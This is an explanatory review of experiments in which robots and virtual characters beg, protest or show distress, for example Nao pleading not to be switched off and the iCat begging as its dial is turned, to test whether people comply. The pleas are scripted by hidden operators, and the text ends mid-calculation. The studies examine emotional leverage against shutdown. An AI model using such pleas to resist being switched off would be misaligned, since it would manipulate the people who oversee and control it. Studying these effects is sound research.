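# Experiments where robots and virtual agents plead or show distress to change human behavior

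## How researchers test whether a machine's distress changes what people do

In a number of experiments on how people treat machines, a robot, an on-screen character or a chatbot begs, protests, cries or looks sad, and a person then has to decide what to do. In one of them, at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, an experimenter shows a student the off button on Nao, a small humanoid robot. The student and Nao then spend about ten minutes planning a week of activities and playing a question game ("pizza or pasta?"). Afterward, a voice from a loudspeaker tells the student that they can switch the robot off. Nao says no, begs the student not to do it, and adds, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again."

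Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) set up this scene in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* to learn whether a robot's objection changes what people do, which is the question behind all experiments of this kind. A *distress display* means words, sounds, facial expressions or movements that would signal fear, pain or sadness in a person or an animal, whether or not the machine feels anything. A *plea* is a distress display that asks the person to do something or not to do it. *Emotional leverage* is the power to change what someone does by displaying an emotion. Most of the machines were simple and operated by a hidden experimenter, so the findings are about the people, not about whether a machine can feel.

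### What people do, how long they wait and what they say

Experimenters can measure the effect of a plea in several ways, most directly by observing behavior. Horstmann and colleagues checked on video whether each student tried to switch Nao off, and they counted an unsuccessful press as a try because the button often needed more than one press.

Researchers also measure *hesitation time*, the seconds between an instruction, offer or plea and the person's action. In the Nao experiment, the clock started when the announcement ended or, if the robot objected, when the objection ended, and it stopped at the first push. Other laboratories start and stop the clock at different points, so times from different studies may not be comparable.

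Finally, researchers ask people what they felt. Horstmann and colleagues used a 20-item anxiety questionnaire ("I am tense"), a slider for how many scruples the person had about switching the robot off, and a blank field for reasons.

These measures can diverge, so they don't all show how much the plea affected someone. One person may feel sorry for the robot and still press the button at once, while another may leave it on because the loudspeaker offered a choice and pressing seemed like a bother. A long pause could reflect pity, surprise, or curiosity about whether the robot will say anything more.

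Economists have had the same problem interpreting decision times. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argued in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* against inferring a mental process from the speed of a choice, because speed also depends on how strongly the person prefers one option. Once they accounted for this in two datasets, neither type of choice was systematically faster. A student who barely cares whether Nao stays on might therefore take as long to decide as one who is badly torn.

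Hoffman and Zhao (2020) point out in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* that self-reports shift with the wording of the question and the person's mood, and that people like to present themselves well. Some adults may not want to admit that they pitied a robot. Self-reports can also differ from physical responses. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, a study of virtual heights, cites a field test in which people on a dimly lit path reported no more fear than people on a well-lit one, although their heart rates rose by 17 percent.

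Another weakness of hesitation time is that Horstmann and colleagues could measure it only for people who tried to switch Nao off. If a plea works best on people who would have hesitated anyway, and they leave the robot on, their hesitation isn't counted. The average could then fall because the plea worked, since it would include only the people the plea failed to persuade.

### The silent robot and the hidden operator

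If a laboratory tests only a begging robot and finds that 20 of 50 people leave it on, it cannot tell whether the plea persuaded them. Some of the 20 may have worried about breaking expensive equipment, some may have liked the robot before it spoke, and some may have thought the experimenter wanted it left on. To measure the plea's effect, researchers also need to know how many people leave a silent robot on. Hoffman and Zhao suggest checking that a hypothesis ends with "compared to...", because if it doesn't, the researcher has probably forgotten the baseline.

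The basic design has at least two groups that go through the same procedure, except that one gets the distress display and the other does not. Researchers use *random assignment*, placing participants in groups by chance, so that soft-hearted people, robot enthusiasts and people in a hurry tend to spread evenly across the groups. If participants chose their own group, or if the begging robot ran in the mornings and the silent one in the afternoons, a difference in outcome might be due to who took part or the time of day.

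Horstmann and colleagues crossed two such comparisons. Nao either chatted about itself and joked or kept strictly to the task, and at the end it either objected or stayed silent, which makes four groups. Researchers can use this design to look for a *moderator*, a factor that makes an effect larger or smaller. For example, a plea might work better from a robot that has been friendly.

A silent robot is an imperfect comparison because a robot that begs not only shows distress but also speaks unprompted, just as the person is about to act. A third group, in which the robot remarks on its battery level at the same moment, would separate the effect of the distress from that of the interruption. Without such a group, researchers can attribute the result only to the two combined.

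Few robots can hold a ten-minute conversation reliably enough for an experiment, so researchers usually use the *Wizard of Oz* method, in which a hidden experimenter controls a machine that seems to act on its own. Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, note that the method requires deception because participants have to believe the machine is acting on its own. In the Nao experiment, the operator sat in another room and chose the robot's next scripted line based on what the student had said.

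A *cover story* hides the purpose of the experiment from participants. Horstmann and colleagues told participants that they were testing a new algorithm, that the cameras were there to catch the robot's mistakes, and that the instructor had to leave to check a data transfer and could not see or hear the session. They explained the off button in passing, along with other functions, and only at the end told participants that they could choose whether to use it. Other experiments also use a *confederate*, a member of the research team who pretends to be another participant.

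Participants may guess that someone is controlling the robot, and *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) lists the instructions, practice sessions and stray clues that might affect how they behave. The operator can also bias the results, since a person who knows which group a participant is in may unintentionally time the robot's lines a little differently. Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 3.7 percent reported measuring the operator's errors and 5.4 percent reported training the operator.

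The researcher explains what was really going on in a *debriefing* afterwards. This is an ethical duty after a deception, and it lets the researcher ask whether the participant realized the story was false.

### Putting a number on the effect

Now imagine that the laboratory described earlier adds a comparison group whose robot stays silent. Of the 50 people who hear the robot plead, 20 leave it on, compared with 10 of the 50 whose robot is silent.

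The *risk difference* is the percentage in one group minus the percentage in the other, or 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points. ("Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the share of people who act a certain way.) By this estimate, the plea changed the outcome for about one person in five.

The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of percentages. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so they are 20/30 with the plea and 10/40 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. The share of people who left the robot on only doubled, so this ratio does not mean they were 2.7 times as likely to do so. Odds ratios also become unstable when an action is rare in one group. If just one of the 50 people with the silent robot had left it on, the odds ratio would be about 33, and if two had, it would be 16. The risk difference would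 move only from 38 points to 36.

A *confidence interval* puts a range around an estimate. If the laboratory ran its experiment over and over and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. For a risk difference, with shares p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

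which here gives 20 ± 17.5, or roughly 2.5 to 37.5 points. With the same percentages but only 20 people per group, the interval would run from about −8 to 48, and the data would be compatible with a plea that did nothing.

When outcomes are measured in seconds or ratings, researchers often report *partial eta squared*, the share of variation in the outcome associated with one factor, after setting aside variation due to any other factors in the design. Suppose 100 people rate their discomfort, half with a plea and half without, and the average is 5 with the plea and 4 without. Each group average is half a point from the overall average of 4.5, so the plea contributes 100 × 0.5² = 25 units of squared variation. If differences among people within the same group contribute another 400, partial eta squared is 25/(25 + 400), or about .06. This figure can't be converted directly into percentage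 points, which makes studies awkward to compare.

Small samples are a persistent problem in this field. Hoffman and Zhao estimate that an experiment with 15 people in each of two groups has about a one in four chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation (a common measure of how widely people's scores spread). Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 64 people per group.

### The media equation

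The expectation that a machine's plea can influence people owes a lot to *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996). Its thesis, the *media equation*, is that people apply social rules to computers and other media as if these were people. Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that because anything that behaved socially was a person for nearly all of human history, the brain responds socially to a machine before it recognizes the difference, if it does at all.

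Reeves and Nass's best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for their opinion, and the experiment checked whether they do the same for a machine. Twenty-two experienced computer users took a short lesson from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer then tested them and praised its own teaching. Half the participants rated the computer on the same machine, and half used a different one across the room. Those who used the same machine rated it better on 20 of 22 adjectives, yet all the participants later denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

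Reeves and Nass rejected the possibility that participants were being polite to the programmer, because no participant reported having thought of the programmer, and those who used two machines assumed that one person had programmed both. Relying on these reports is somewhat at odds with their view that people are not aware of their own social responses to media and so cannot report them.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, measured behavior, not just ratings, in 76 people randomly assigned to four groups. A computer gave useful or mediocre help with a web search, and then either the same computer or an identical one asked for help in comparing colors. After useful help, people did an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them and 5.9 for the other one. Neither computer showed distress, so the result supports only the general idea that a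 social rule can change how much people do for a machine.

Reeves and Nass separated their thesis from *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. They thought that few adults really believe a computer has such qualities, but that people respond to it socially anyway. *Perceived animacy*, how alive a machine seems to the person dealing with it, also differs from anthropomorphism, since a robot could seem alive in the way a beetle does without seeming human. These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without in some sense believing in it, and argues that neither their words nor their reaction times establish what they attribute.

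The founding result did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", another name for this line of research). The original journal version compared groups of ten and found average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. In the replication, both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but acknowledges other possibilities. For example, people today may assume that all computers share data, and so be polite to both.

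The replication is far larger than the original, and it counts heavily against the claim that everyone responds socially to every medium, automatically and regardless of experience. It counts less against the weaker claim that people sometimes apply social rules to machines that give strong enough social cues. A desktop computer that displays text gives very few, whereas Nao has a face and a voice and says that it is scared. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give richer cues. Even then, people may respond less strongly to a machine than to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had people answer an interviewer labeled either human or computer, and participants worked harder to make a good impression on the "human".

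## Giving electric shocks to a virtual learner and to a robot

Two groups of researchers adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells a participant to keep hurting someone who protests. One group replaced the victim with a virtual woman and the other with a robot. Using Milgram's procedure let them compare their results with how people respond to a human's pleas in a similar situation, though the comparison is not straightforward.

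### Milgram's procedure and its different baselines

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the original experiments in 1961 and 1962. The version in Milgram (1963), *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, had 40 participants, all men, who thought they had signed up for a study of memory. Each met a confederate, a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another participant. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", and the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher tested him on word pairs and pressed a switch to shock him for each mistake, moving up a panel of 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the teachers believed they were real. On average, they rated the pain of the last few shocks at 13.4 on a 14-point scale.

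The learner's distress was scripted. In this version he made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that. If the teacher balked, the experimenter went through four fixed prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session only if the teacher still refused. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65 percent) continued to 450 volts, and many participants sweated, trembled or stuttered. Of the 14 who refused, nine stopped right after one of the two bouts of pounding.

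In most other versions the learner also shouted. He first demanded to be let out at 150 volts, according to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*. Intropsych, an online textbook, quotes one of the learner's later lines: "I refuse to go on with the experiment! Get me out of here!"

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results of all 23 versions. These five differ mainly in what the teacher could hear, see or feel of the learner:

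| Learner's situation | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, shouts protests | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Next room, shouts protests and mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Same room as the teacher | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, teacher holds his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Later papers quote different baselines because they refer to different conditions. 65 percent of teachers went to 450 volts when the learner was in the next room, and 40 percent did when the learner sat close to them. In a pilot where the learner showed no distress, almost every teacher went to 450 volts, according to Scientific American. The protests therefore seem to have stopped about a third of the teachers when heard through a wall, and more when the learner was in the room.

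None of these percentages is very precise. When Milgram reran the heart-trouble version with different actors, 20 of 40 teachers obeyed fully instead of 26. He also ran the versions at different times and compared them afterward, as the psychologist Tomasz Grzyb pointed out to Medical Xpress (2024). Grzyb and his colleagues at SWPS University in Poland wanted to vary the distances within a single experiment. According to the abstract of *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), they found that people obeyed less when the learner was near, as Milgram had, and more when the experimenter was near.

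### A virtual woman who asks to stop

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, moved Milgram's procedure into virtual reality at University College London. They wanted to know whether people would respond to a virtual person's suffering as if it were real, even though they knew it was not. Participants wore 3D glasses in a small room with screens for walls and saw a life-size woman, obviously not a real person, seated behind a partition. A real experimenter sat beside the participant, and a fake shock machine stood on the desk. The woman gave 20 wrong answers, so a participant who followed the instructions gave 20 shocks.

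Twenty-three people saw and heard the virtual learner throughout. She showed more and more discomfort and protested that she had "never agreed to this". At the 11th question she shouted, "Stop the experiment!" The experimenter reminded the participant that failing to answer counted as a wrong answer, and she snapped back, "Don't listen to him, I don't want to continue!" After the second-to-last shock, her head slumped forward and she stopped responding. The other 11 saw her only for a few seconds at the start and then read her answers as text, and she never protested.

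Slater and colleagues put much less pressure on participants than Milgram had. When a participant turned to the experimenter for guidance, he said it was best for the experiment to continue, but he also said twice in the same sentence that they could stop whenever they wanted.

Six of the 23 people who saw and heard the woman stopped early (26 percent), and none of the 11 who read her answers did. Both groups were very small. If the same six people would have stopped whichever group they were in, chance alone would have put all six in the larger one about one time in 13. A better reason to take the result seriously is that people rarely quit such experiments. Slater and colleagues had put hundreds of participants through virtual environments since the early 1990s, and only about five had withdrawn, all because of simulator sickness.

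The timing of the withdrawals is odd if the pleas caused them. Three of the six people who withdrew did so only after the woman seemed to have passed out, when she was no longer asking for anything. The others stopped after 9, 16 and 18 shocks. All 23 participants gave the next shock, the sixth, after she shouted "Stop the experiment!" However, Slater and colleagues had excluded one person who stopped after only five shocks, and they give no other reason for the exclusion. That person quit at or just before the woman's most direct plea. Including them would bring the number who withdrew to 7 of 24, or 29 percent.

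Many more people thought about stopping than actually did. Twelve of the 23 said afterward that they had wanted to stop, compared with 1 of the 11 in the text group. Five of those twelve knew Milgram's study well. Slater and colleagues found no statistical evidence that this knowledge made a difference, but they could not rule it out.

The researchers also recorded physical responses. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and so indicates arousal, was similar in the two groups during the early shocks. During the later ones, it was higher among people who could see and hear the woman. Their average heart rate climbed from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 early in the task and, as her protests grew, to 78 near its end. In the text group, it rose from 78 to 82 and then fell to 79. Because the groups started at different levels, the direction of change within each group is more informative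 than the difference between their averages. Heart rate also became less variable around the shocks in the group that saw her, but not in the text group. Reduced variability is a sign of stress.

A questionnaire about bodily symptoms such as trembling gives less convincing evidence. The median score rose from 7.6 to 14.8 in the group that saw the virtual learner and from 12.1 to 17.4 in the text group. Only the first rise was statistically significant, but the second was not much smaller, and the text group had half as many participants.

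The largest difference was in hesitation time. At the 28th question, the woman stared at the participant and said nothing. Slater and colleagues timed how long participants waited after reading out the question before saying "Incorrect", the word that announced a shock. The median was 23 seconds in the group that saw her and 7 seconds in the text group. One person who saw her took 78 seconds. Eight people who saw her read the question out again, but nobody in the text group did.

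Slater and colleagues interpret the waiting as a way of putting off the shock, and it may partly have been. But the woman had sometimes paused and looked around before answering earlier questions, as if thinking, so some people may just have been giving her time to answer. That would still be a social response to a virtual character, but not to her distress.

The comparison also changed three things at once, since the text group had no face, no voice and no protests. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect written protests or a voice alone would have had. In a pilot with three people, the woman was visible but showed no discomfort. One participant still saw discomfort in her and felt uneasy about continuing, which suggests that seeing a face may be enough to make some people uneasy.

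### Helping her while shocking her

Two participants in the London experiment admitted that they had stressed the correct answer when reading out the options, to help the woman. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) measured this behavior systematically. In this study, 40 male students gave shocks to a virtual male student, and the experimenter used only the mildest of Milgram's prods. Six of the 40 (15 percent) quit, but the researchers focused mainly on what participants did while they obeyed.

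Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues recorded each participant's voice and calculated how much louder he read the correct word than the others. The correct word appeared in capital letters, which might make anyone read it louder, so another 20 men read the same words in the same virtual room with no learner present. The men with a learner stressed the correct word more. The researchers had first asked half of these men to think about science and the other half to think about being a student in London. They estimated a 99 percent probability that the science half stressed the word more than the control group did, and a 90 percent probability that the student half did.

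The control group is a weak point because its 20 men took part later, were about five years older on average, and had nobody to read to. People may speak more flatly in an empty room, whether or not they would have pitied a learner. A virtual student who took the shocks calmly would have been a better comparison.

The participants also took longer over their last two shocks than over the earlier ones. The men who had been thinking about science probably hesitated longer and stressed the correct word more, yet they reported a smaller rise in stress (about 16 points, against 29 in the other half). The questionnaire and the response times therefore support opposite conclusions about which half cared more about the learner. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues suggest that helping the learner relieved these men's stress, but they proposed this after seeing the data. The evidence is stronger for their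 main conclusion, that people can be concerned for a victim and still go on shocking him.

Psychologists distinguish *empathic concern*, which is caring about another person's welfare, from *personal distress*, which is one's own discomfort at seeing them suffer. Cheetham and colleagues (2009) tried to tell the two apart in *Virtual milgram* using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Sixteen female students in Zurich lay in a scanner and gave the virtual woman from the London study shocks of 75, 150 or 225 volts for her mistakes. After each shock, they watched her scream and grimace for three seconds.

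The right amygdala and other areas that process emotion were more active when students watched the learner in pain than when they watched her after a correct answer. Activity did not increase in the anterior cingulate cortex or the insula, which earlier studies had linked to sharing another person's pain. Students who scored higher on a personal-distress questionnaire had stronger responses in several areas, but empathic-concern scores did not predict differences in any area. Cheetham and colleagues take this to mean that the woman's pain made students uncomfortable but did not make them feel concern for her.

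The researchers call these findings exploratory, and a sample of 16 people is too small for them to be anything more. Inferring a feeling from an active brain region is at least as risky as inferring one from a reaction time. Most of the students said afterward that the woman had looked angry, so some of the response may have been to anger rather than pain. The students' behavior hardly changed. All but two pressed the shock button every time they were supposed to. They were slower to press it than to press the button for a correct answer, but no slower when the shock was stronger.

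### A robot that begs

Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, put a robot in the learner's place in an experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *Punishable AI*, describe the robot as a Lego robot. It stood on a table in front of the participant, and cables connected it to the console that supposedly gave the shocks. Its face could show emotions, and its arms shook harder as the voltage went up. A synthesized voice from a loudspeaker said things like "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage."

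The participants were 20 students and employees of the university. The experimenter told them that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity, and that they had to give the shocks even if the robot refused to go on. He stayed in the room and urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue, up to three times.

All 20 participants went to 450 volts. Bartneck and colleagues write that the participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. They compared this with the version of Milgram's experiment in which the learner was in the same room as the participant. In that version, 40 percent went to 450 volts and the average last shock was 315 volts. They concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than other people, and that this is a limit of the media equation.

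The same-room version is the natural baseline because the robot was within reach. Horstmann and colleagues also quote its 40 percent when they describe this experiment, whereas Rossmy and colleagues use 65 percent. The gap between robot and human is large on either baseline, at 60 points for the first and 35 for the second. However, the robot result comes from only 20 participants, and zero refusals in a sample that small is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 17 percent.

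The experiment can't show whether the robot's begging had any effect, because there was no silent robot for comparison. If Bartneck and colleagues had tested one and everyone had gone to 450 volts with it too, the pleas would seem to have done nothing, even if they had made people miserable, because the only recorded outcome was the last voltage. A participant who tried to quit three times would count as 450, the same as one who never hesitated. Neither published account reports how many people tried to stop or how much urging they needed.

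Bartneck and Hu (2008) acknowledged part of this problem in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, warning of a *ceiling effect* because people might have gone further if the console had allowed it. They therefore ran a second experiment with a more drastic act, in which 25 students had to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer. This robot made no plea, so the experiment provides little evidence about distress displays. They planned to measure how long people hesitated and how often the experimenter had to insist, but a camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the participants.

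### Authority, or knowing that nothing is hurt

The 20 Eindhoven participants had an experimenter in the room telling them to go on, which could have hidden an effect of the robot's distress. Milgram's results show how much difference such pressure can make. When the experimenter left the teachers to continue on their own, full obedience fell to 9 of 40. When the teachers could choose the shock level themselves, only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts, according to Haslam and colleagues' figures. The 25 of 40 who obeyed in the standard version were presumably not much more callous than these men, but they had an experimenter insisting that they continue. People could likewise care a good deal about a robot's plea and still obey an experimenter who says that they must continue.

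Authority doesn't easily explain why fewer people stopped for the robot than for a human, though. Bartneck's experimenter urged people three times and Milgram's had four prods, so the pressure was, if anything, weaker in Bartneck's study, yet more people obeyed. The obvious explanation is that they didn't believe they were hurting anything. Rossmy and colleagues note that participants have questioned whether electric shocks do anything to a robot, while Milgram's teachers rated the learner's pain near the top of the scale.

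This argument depends on comparing Dutch students and staff in the 2000s with American men in the early 1960s. Some of the Eindhoven participants may also have recognized Milgram's experiment and guessed that the shocks were fake, which would have made it easier to keep giving them.

A quarter of Slater's participants stopped giving shocks to the virtual woman, even though they also knew for certain that nobody was being hurt. (Bartneck and Hu report that 17 of 20 gave every shock, but the correct figure is 17 of 23.) Unlike the participants in the robot experiment, they were repeatedly told that they were free to leave, and they faced a life-size human figure instead of a small robot with a synthetic voice. Either difference could explain why more of them stopped. The woman's protests were also milder than those of Milgram's actor. One participant said that he wasn't too upset because she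 didn't scream at him or insult him.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to a begging or a silent robot and, within each group, either insist that they continue or let them decide. If the begging made a difference only when nobody insisted, authority would have been masking its effect. If it made no difference even then, the better explanation would be that people know nothing is hurt, at least with a robot as simple as this one. None of these studies used this design, and later experiments in which people were told to switch off an objecting robot have a similar problem.

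## Switching off a robot that begs: the iCat and Nao experiments

In the Eindhoven study led by Christoph Bartneck, an experimenter stayed in the room and urged people on when the Lego robot begged them to stop. Bartneck also worked on a later study in which people were alone with a begging robot and nobody pressed them if they hesitated. Horstmann's group in Duisburg-Essen then let participants choose whether to switch the robot off and, unlike Bartneck's group, compared a robot that begged with one that stayed silent.

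### The iCat and its dial

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) used the iCat, a 38-centimeter Philips robot with a cat's face that could look happy, surprised, angry or sad. The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an astronaut pulls out its memory modules and its speech slows.

Participants first read instructions saying that the study was meant to develop the robot's personality through a game, that they would have to switch the robot off afterward, and that doing so would erase its memory and personality forever. The experimenter then left, and each participant played Mastermind with the iCat for eight minutes. In Mastermind, players work out a hidden sequence of colors from feedback on their guesses. The iCat was on the participant's side and suggested colors.

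The researchers varied whether software gave the iCat good or poor suggestions, and whether the iCat asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. A hidden operator controlled the robot from another room.

When the eight minutes were up, the experimenter told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The iCat immediately started begging, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" The participant had to switch it off by turning a dial. The iCat's speech slowed as the dial moved toward "off" and sped up again if the participant turned it back. Hesitation time was the time between the instruction and the dial being fully off.

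Forty-nine people took part, and the researchers analyzed 38 of them. They dropped the first seven because a software error had given them the same puzzle several times, and four more because something went wrong with the procedure. One of those four had switched the robot off before anyone told him to. All 38 of the others switched it off too, but some took much longer than others:

| iCat's suggestions | iCat's manner | Participants | Average hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
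|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Agreeable | 8 | 34.5 | 23.1 |
| Good | Disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 | 8.9 |
| Poor | Agreeable | 11 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Poor | Disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 | 6.1 |

Press reports usually compare the top and bottom rows, where people took almost three times as long to switch off the smart, agreeable iCat as the stupid, disagreeable one. Each factor made a smaller difference on its own. People took about 25 seconds to switch off an agreeable robot and 13 for a disagreeable one, and about 25 seconds for a smart robot and 15 for a stupid one. Both differences were statistically significant, though the effect of intelligence only just reached significance.

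The 34.5 seconds is a rough figure because the top group had eight people and their times varied widely. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that readers should treat the results "with great care".

The bigger limitation is that the iCat begged in all four groups, so the experiment can't show what effect the begging had. It tests whether intelligence and agreeableness change how people respond to a begging robot. In NPR's radio story about the study, carried by GBH as *No mercy for robots* (2013), the reporter asks, for comparison, how long it takes to switch off a stereo. A silent iCat would be a better comparison, but nobody tested one.

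The switch-off times also include the begging, so someone who politely let the iCat finish its sentence and then switched it off without hesitating would still take several seconds. This may matter more in the agreeable groups, where people had just spent eight minutes taking polite turns with the robot.

Some people clearly did more than wait for a pause. Bartneck told NPR that participants argued with the robot, apologized to it, and said they really had to switch it off now, but still didn't. In a video from the experiment, one woman announces, "I will switch you off!" but doesn't turn the dial. When people did turn it, they took one to two seconds on average. The robot's slowing speech probably had little influence because most people would have heard it only briefly.

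### Did people hesitate because the robot seemed alive?

Bartneck and colleagues used hesitation as a measure of perceived animacy. They reasoned that people would readily switch off something they regarded as a machine, as long as its owner allowed it, but would hesitate if they thought it was alive. Participants hesitated longer with the smart, agreeable iCat, so the researchers concluded that it had seemed more alive to participants.

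This conclusion assumes what the experiment was supposed to find out. The experiment did not separately measure how alive the robot seemed, so people could equally have hesitated for other reasons. Bartneck and colleagues discuss one in their conference paper. A smart robot may seem more expensive, and people are more reluctant to destroy a Fabergé egg than a chocolate one. They thought this less likely than their own explanation, but proposed checking whether ratings of animacy were related to what people did. If they were not, one could start to consider factors such as cost.

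Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues then ran that check with 62 students in Kyoto and reported it in *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?* (2009). The game, the warning about erasure and the begging were the same as before. Twenty-seven students played with the iCat and 35 with Robovie II, a 114-centimeter robot with a head and movable arms. Afterward, each student rated the robot on six scales, such as "dead" to "alive" and "mechanical" to "organic".

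Students who rated their robot as more alive or more intelligent did not take significantly longer to switch it off, though the two ratings correlated with each other (.56). Students hesitated about equally long with the two robots, although one had a humanlike body and the other was a cat's head on a small base.

By the researchers' own criterion, this counts against reading hesitation as a sign that the robot seemed alive. But in *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot’s Embodiment*, their first report on the Kyoto data, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2007) suggested that a robot's behavior may matter more than its body for how alive it seems. They reasoned that the robot's behavior had affected hesitation in the Netherlands, while its body had made no difference to hesitation in Japan. That argument works only if hesitation measures animacy, which the missing correlation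 calls into question.

The Kyoto result is also inconclusive. With 62 participants, the study had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .35, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. Both robots also gave good advice and asked politely before giving it, so there may have been less variation in hesitation to explain.

Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people were slow to switch off the iCat in the first experiment. Participants liked playing with the stupid iCat more than with the smart one (averages of 5.2 and 5.5, against 4.1 and 4.6, on what appears to be a seven-point scale), but they switched the stupid one off sooner.

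### Nobody forced them

Several press accounts describe the iCat experiment as a Milgram experiment with someone present to enforce the order to switch the robot off. Vincent (2018), in *New study finds it’s harder to turn off a robot*, writes that "observing scientists" forced participants to do so. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* repeats the claim but mentions only one observing scientist. NPR's story describes a scientist "modeled on Milgram's" who makes clear that the robot must be switched off.

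The paper describes a milder procedure. The experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie from another room, and Bartneck and colleagues state that participants "were not forced or further encouraged" to comply and could have left the robot on. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* reports this correctly. The confusion may come from the researchers' own comparisons with Milgram. In their paper on the Kyoto experiment, Bartneck and colleagues call the procedure "inspired by" his work and remark that it "never became necessary to force the participants", which a reader could take to mean that the experimenter was ready to insist. They repeat in the same paper that nobody pushed the participants.

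Still, participants weren't choosing freely in the ordinary sense. The sheet told them they would have to switch the robot off, and in the Dutch experiment a voice then told them to do it. Neither paper mentions telling participants they could refuse. Some may have assumed that switching the robot off was the last step of the task they were paid five euros to do.

### Nao and the optional off switch

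Horstmann and colleagues changed both features by making switching off optional and having Nao plead with only about half of the participants. They recruited 89 people and analyzed data from 85, after losing four to technical problems. Nearly all were students, and the average age was about 23.

Half of the participants met a friendly Nao. When someone chose pizza over pasta, it replied that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. While planning the week, it mentioned that Saturday was its birthday and that it hoped for many presents. The other half met a Nao that kept to the task. It noted that the person preferred pizza, said this had worked well, and moved on.

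At the end, the voice from the loudspeaker explained that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao then either stayed silent or cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and went on, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!" (The dialogue is a translation from German, and people understood the last line in different ways. Some took it as fear of the dark, and one woman remembered it as fear of not waking up again.)

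The offer sounded less optional to participants than its wording suggests. When asked to rate it from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), they gave an average answer of 2.9. The answers varied so widely that many participants must have heard a request and many others a free choice.

| Nao's manner | At the end | Left Nao on | Average hesitation of those who tried to switch it off (seconds) | Standard deviation |
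|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Pleaded | 5 of 21 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Friendly | Silent | None | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Businesslike | Pleaded | 8 of 22 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Businesslike | Silent | 1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left Nao on (30.2 percent), compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it (2.4 percent). The difference is about 28 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42. If the estimate is right, the plea changed the decision of more than one person in four.

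The effect looks much larger as an odds ratio. The odds of leaving Nao on were 13/30 with the plea and 1/41 without it, a ratio of 17.8. But the 95 percent interval is wide, so the data are compatible with anything from about a doubling of the odds to about a 140-fold increase.

A single person causes most of that uncertainty. Statisticians calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, using a standard error that depends on the four counts in the comparison. In the formula given in *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data*, this is the square root of the sum of their reciprocals:

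√(1/13 + 1/30 + 1/1 + 1/41) ≈ 1.07

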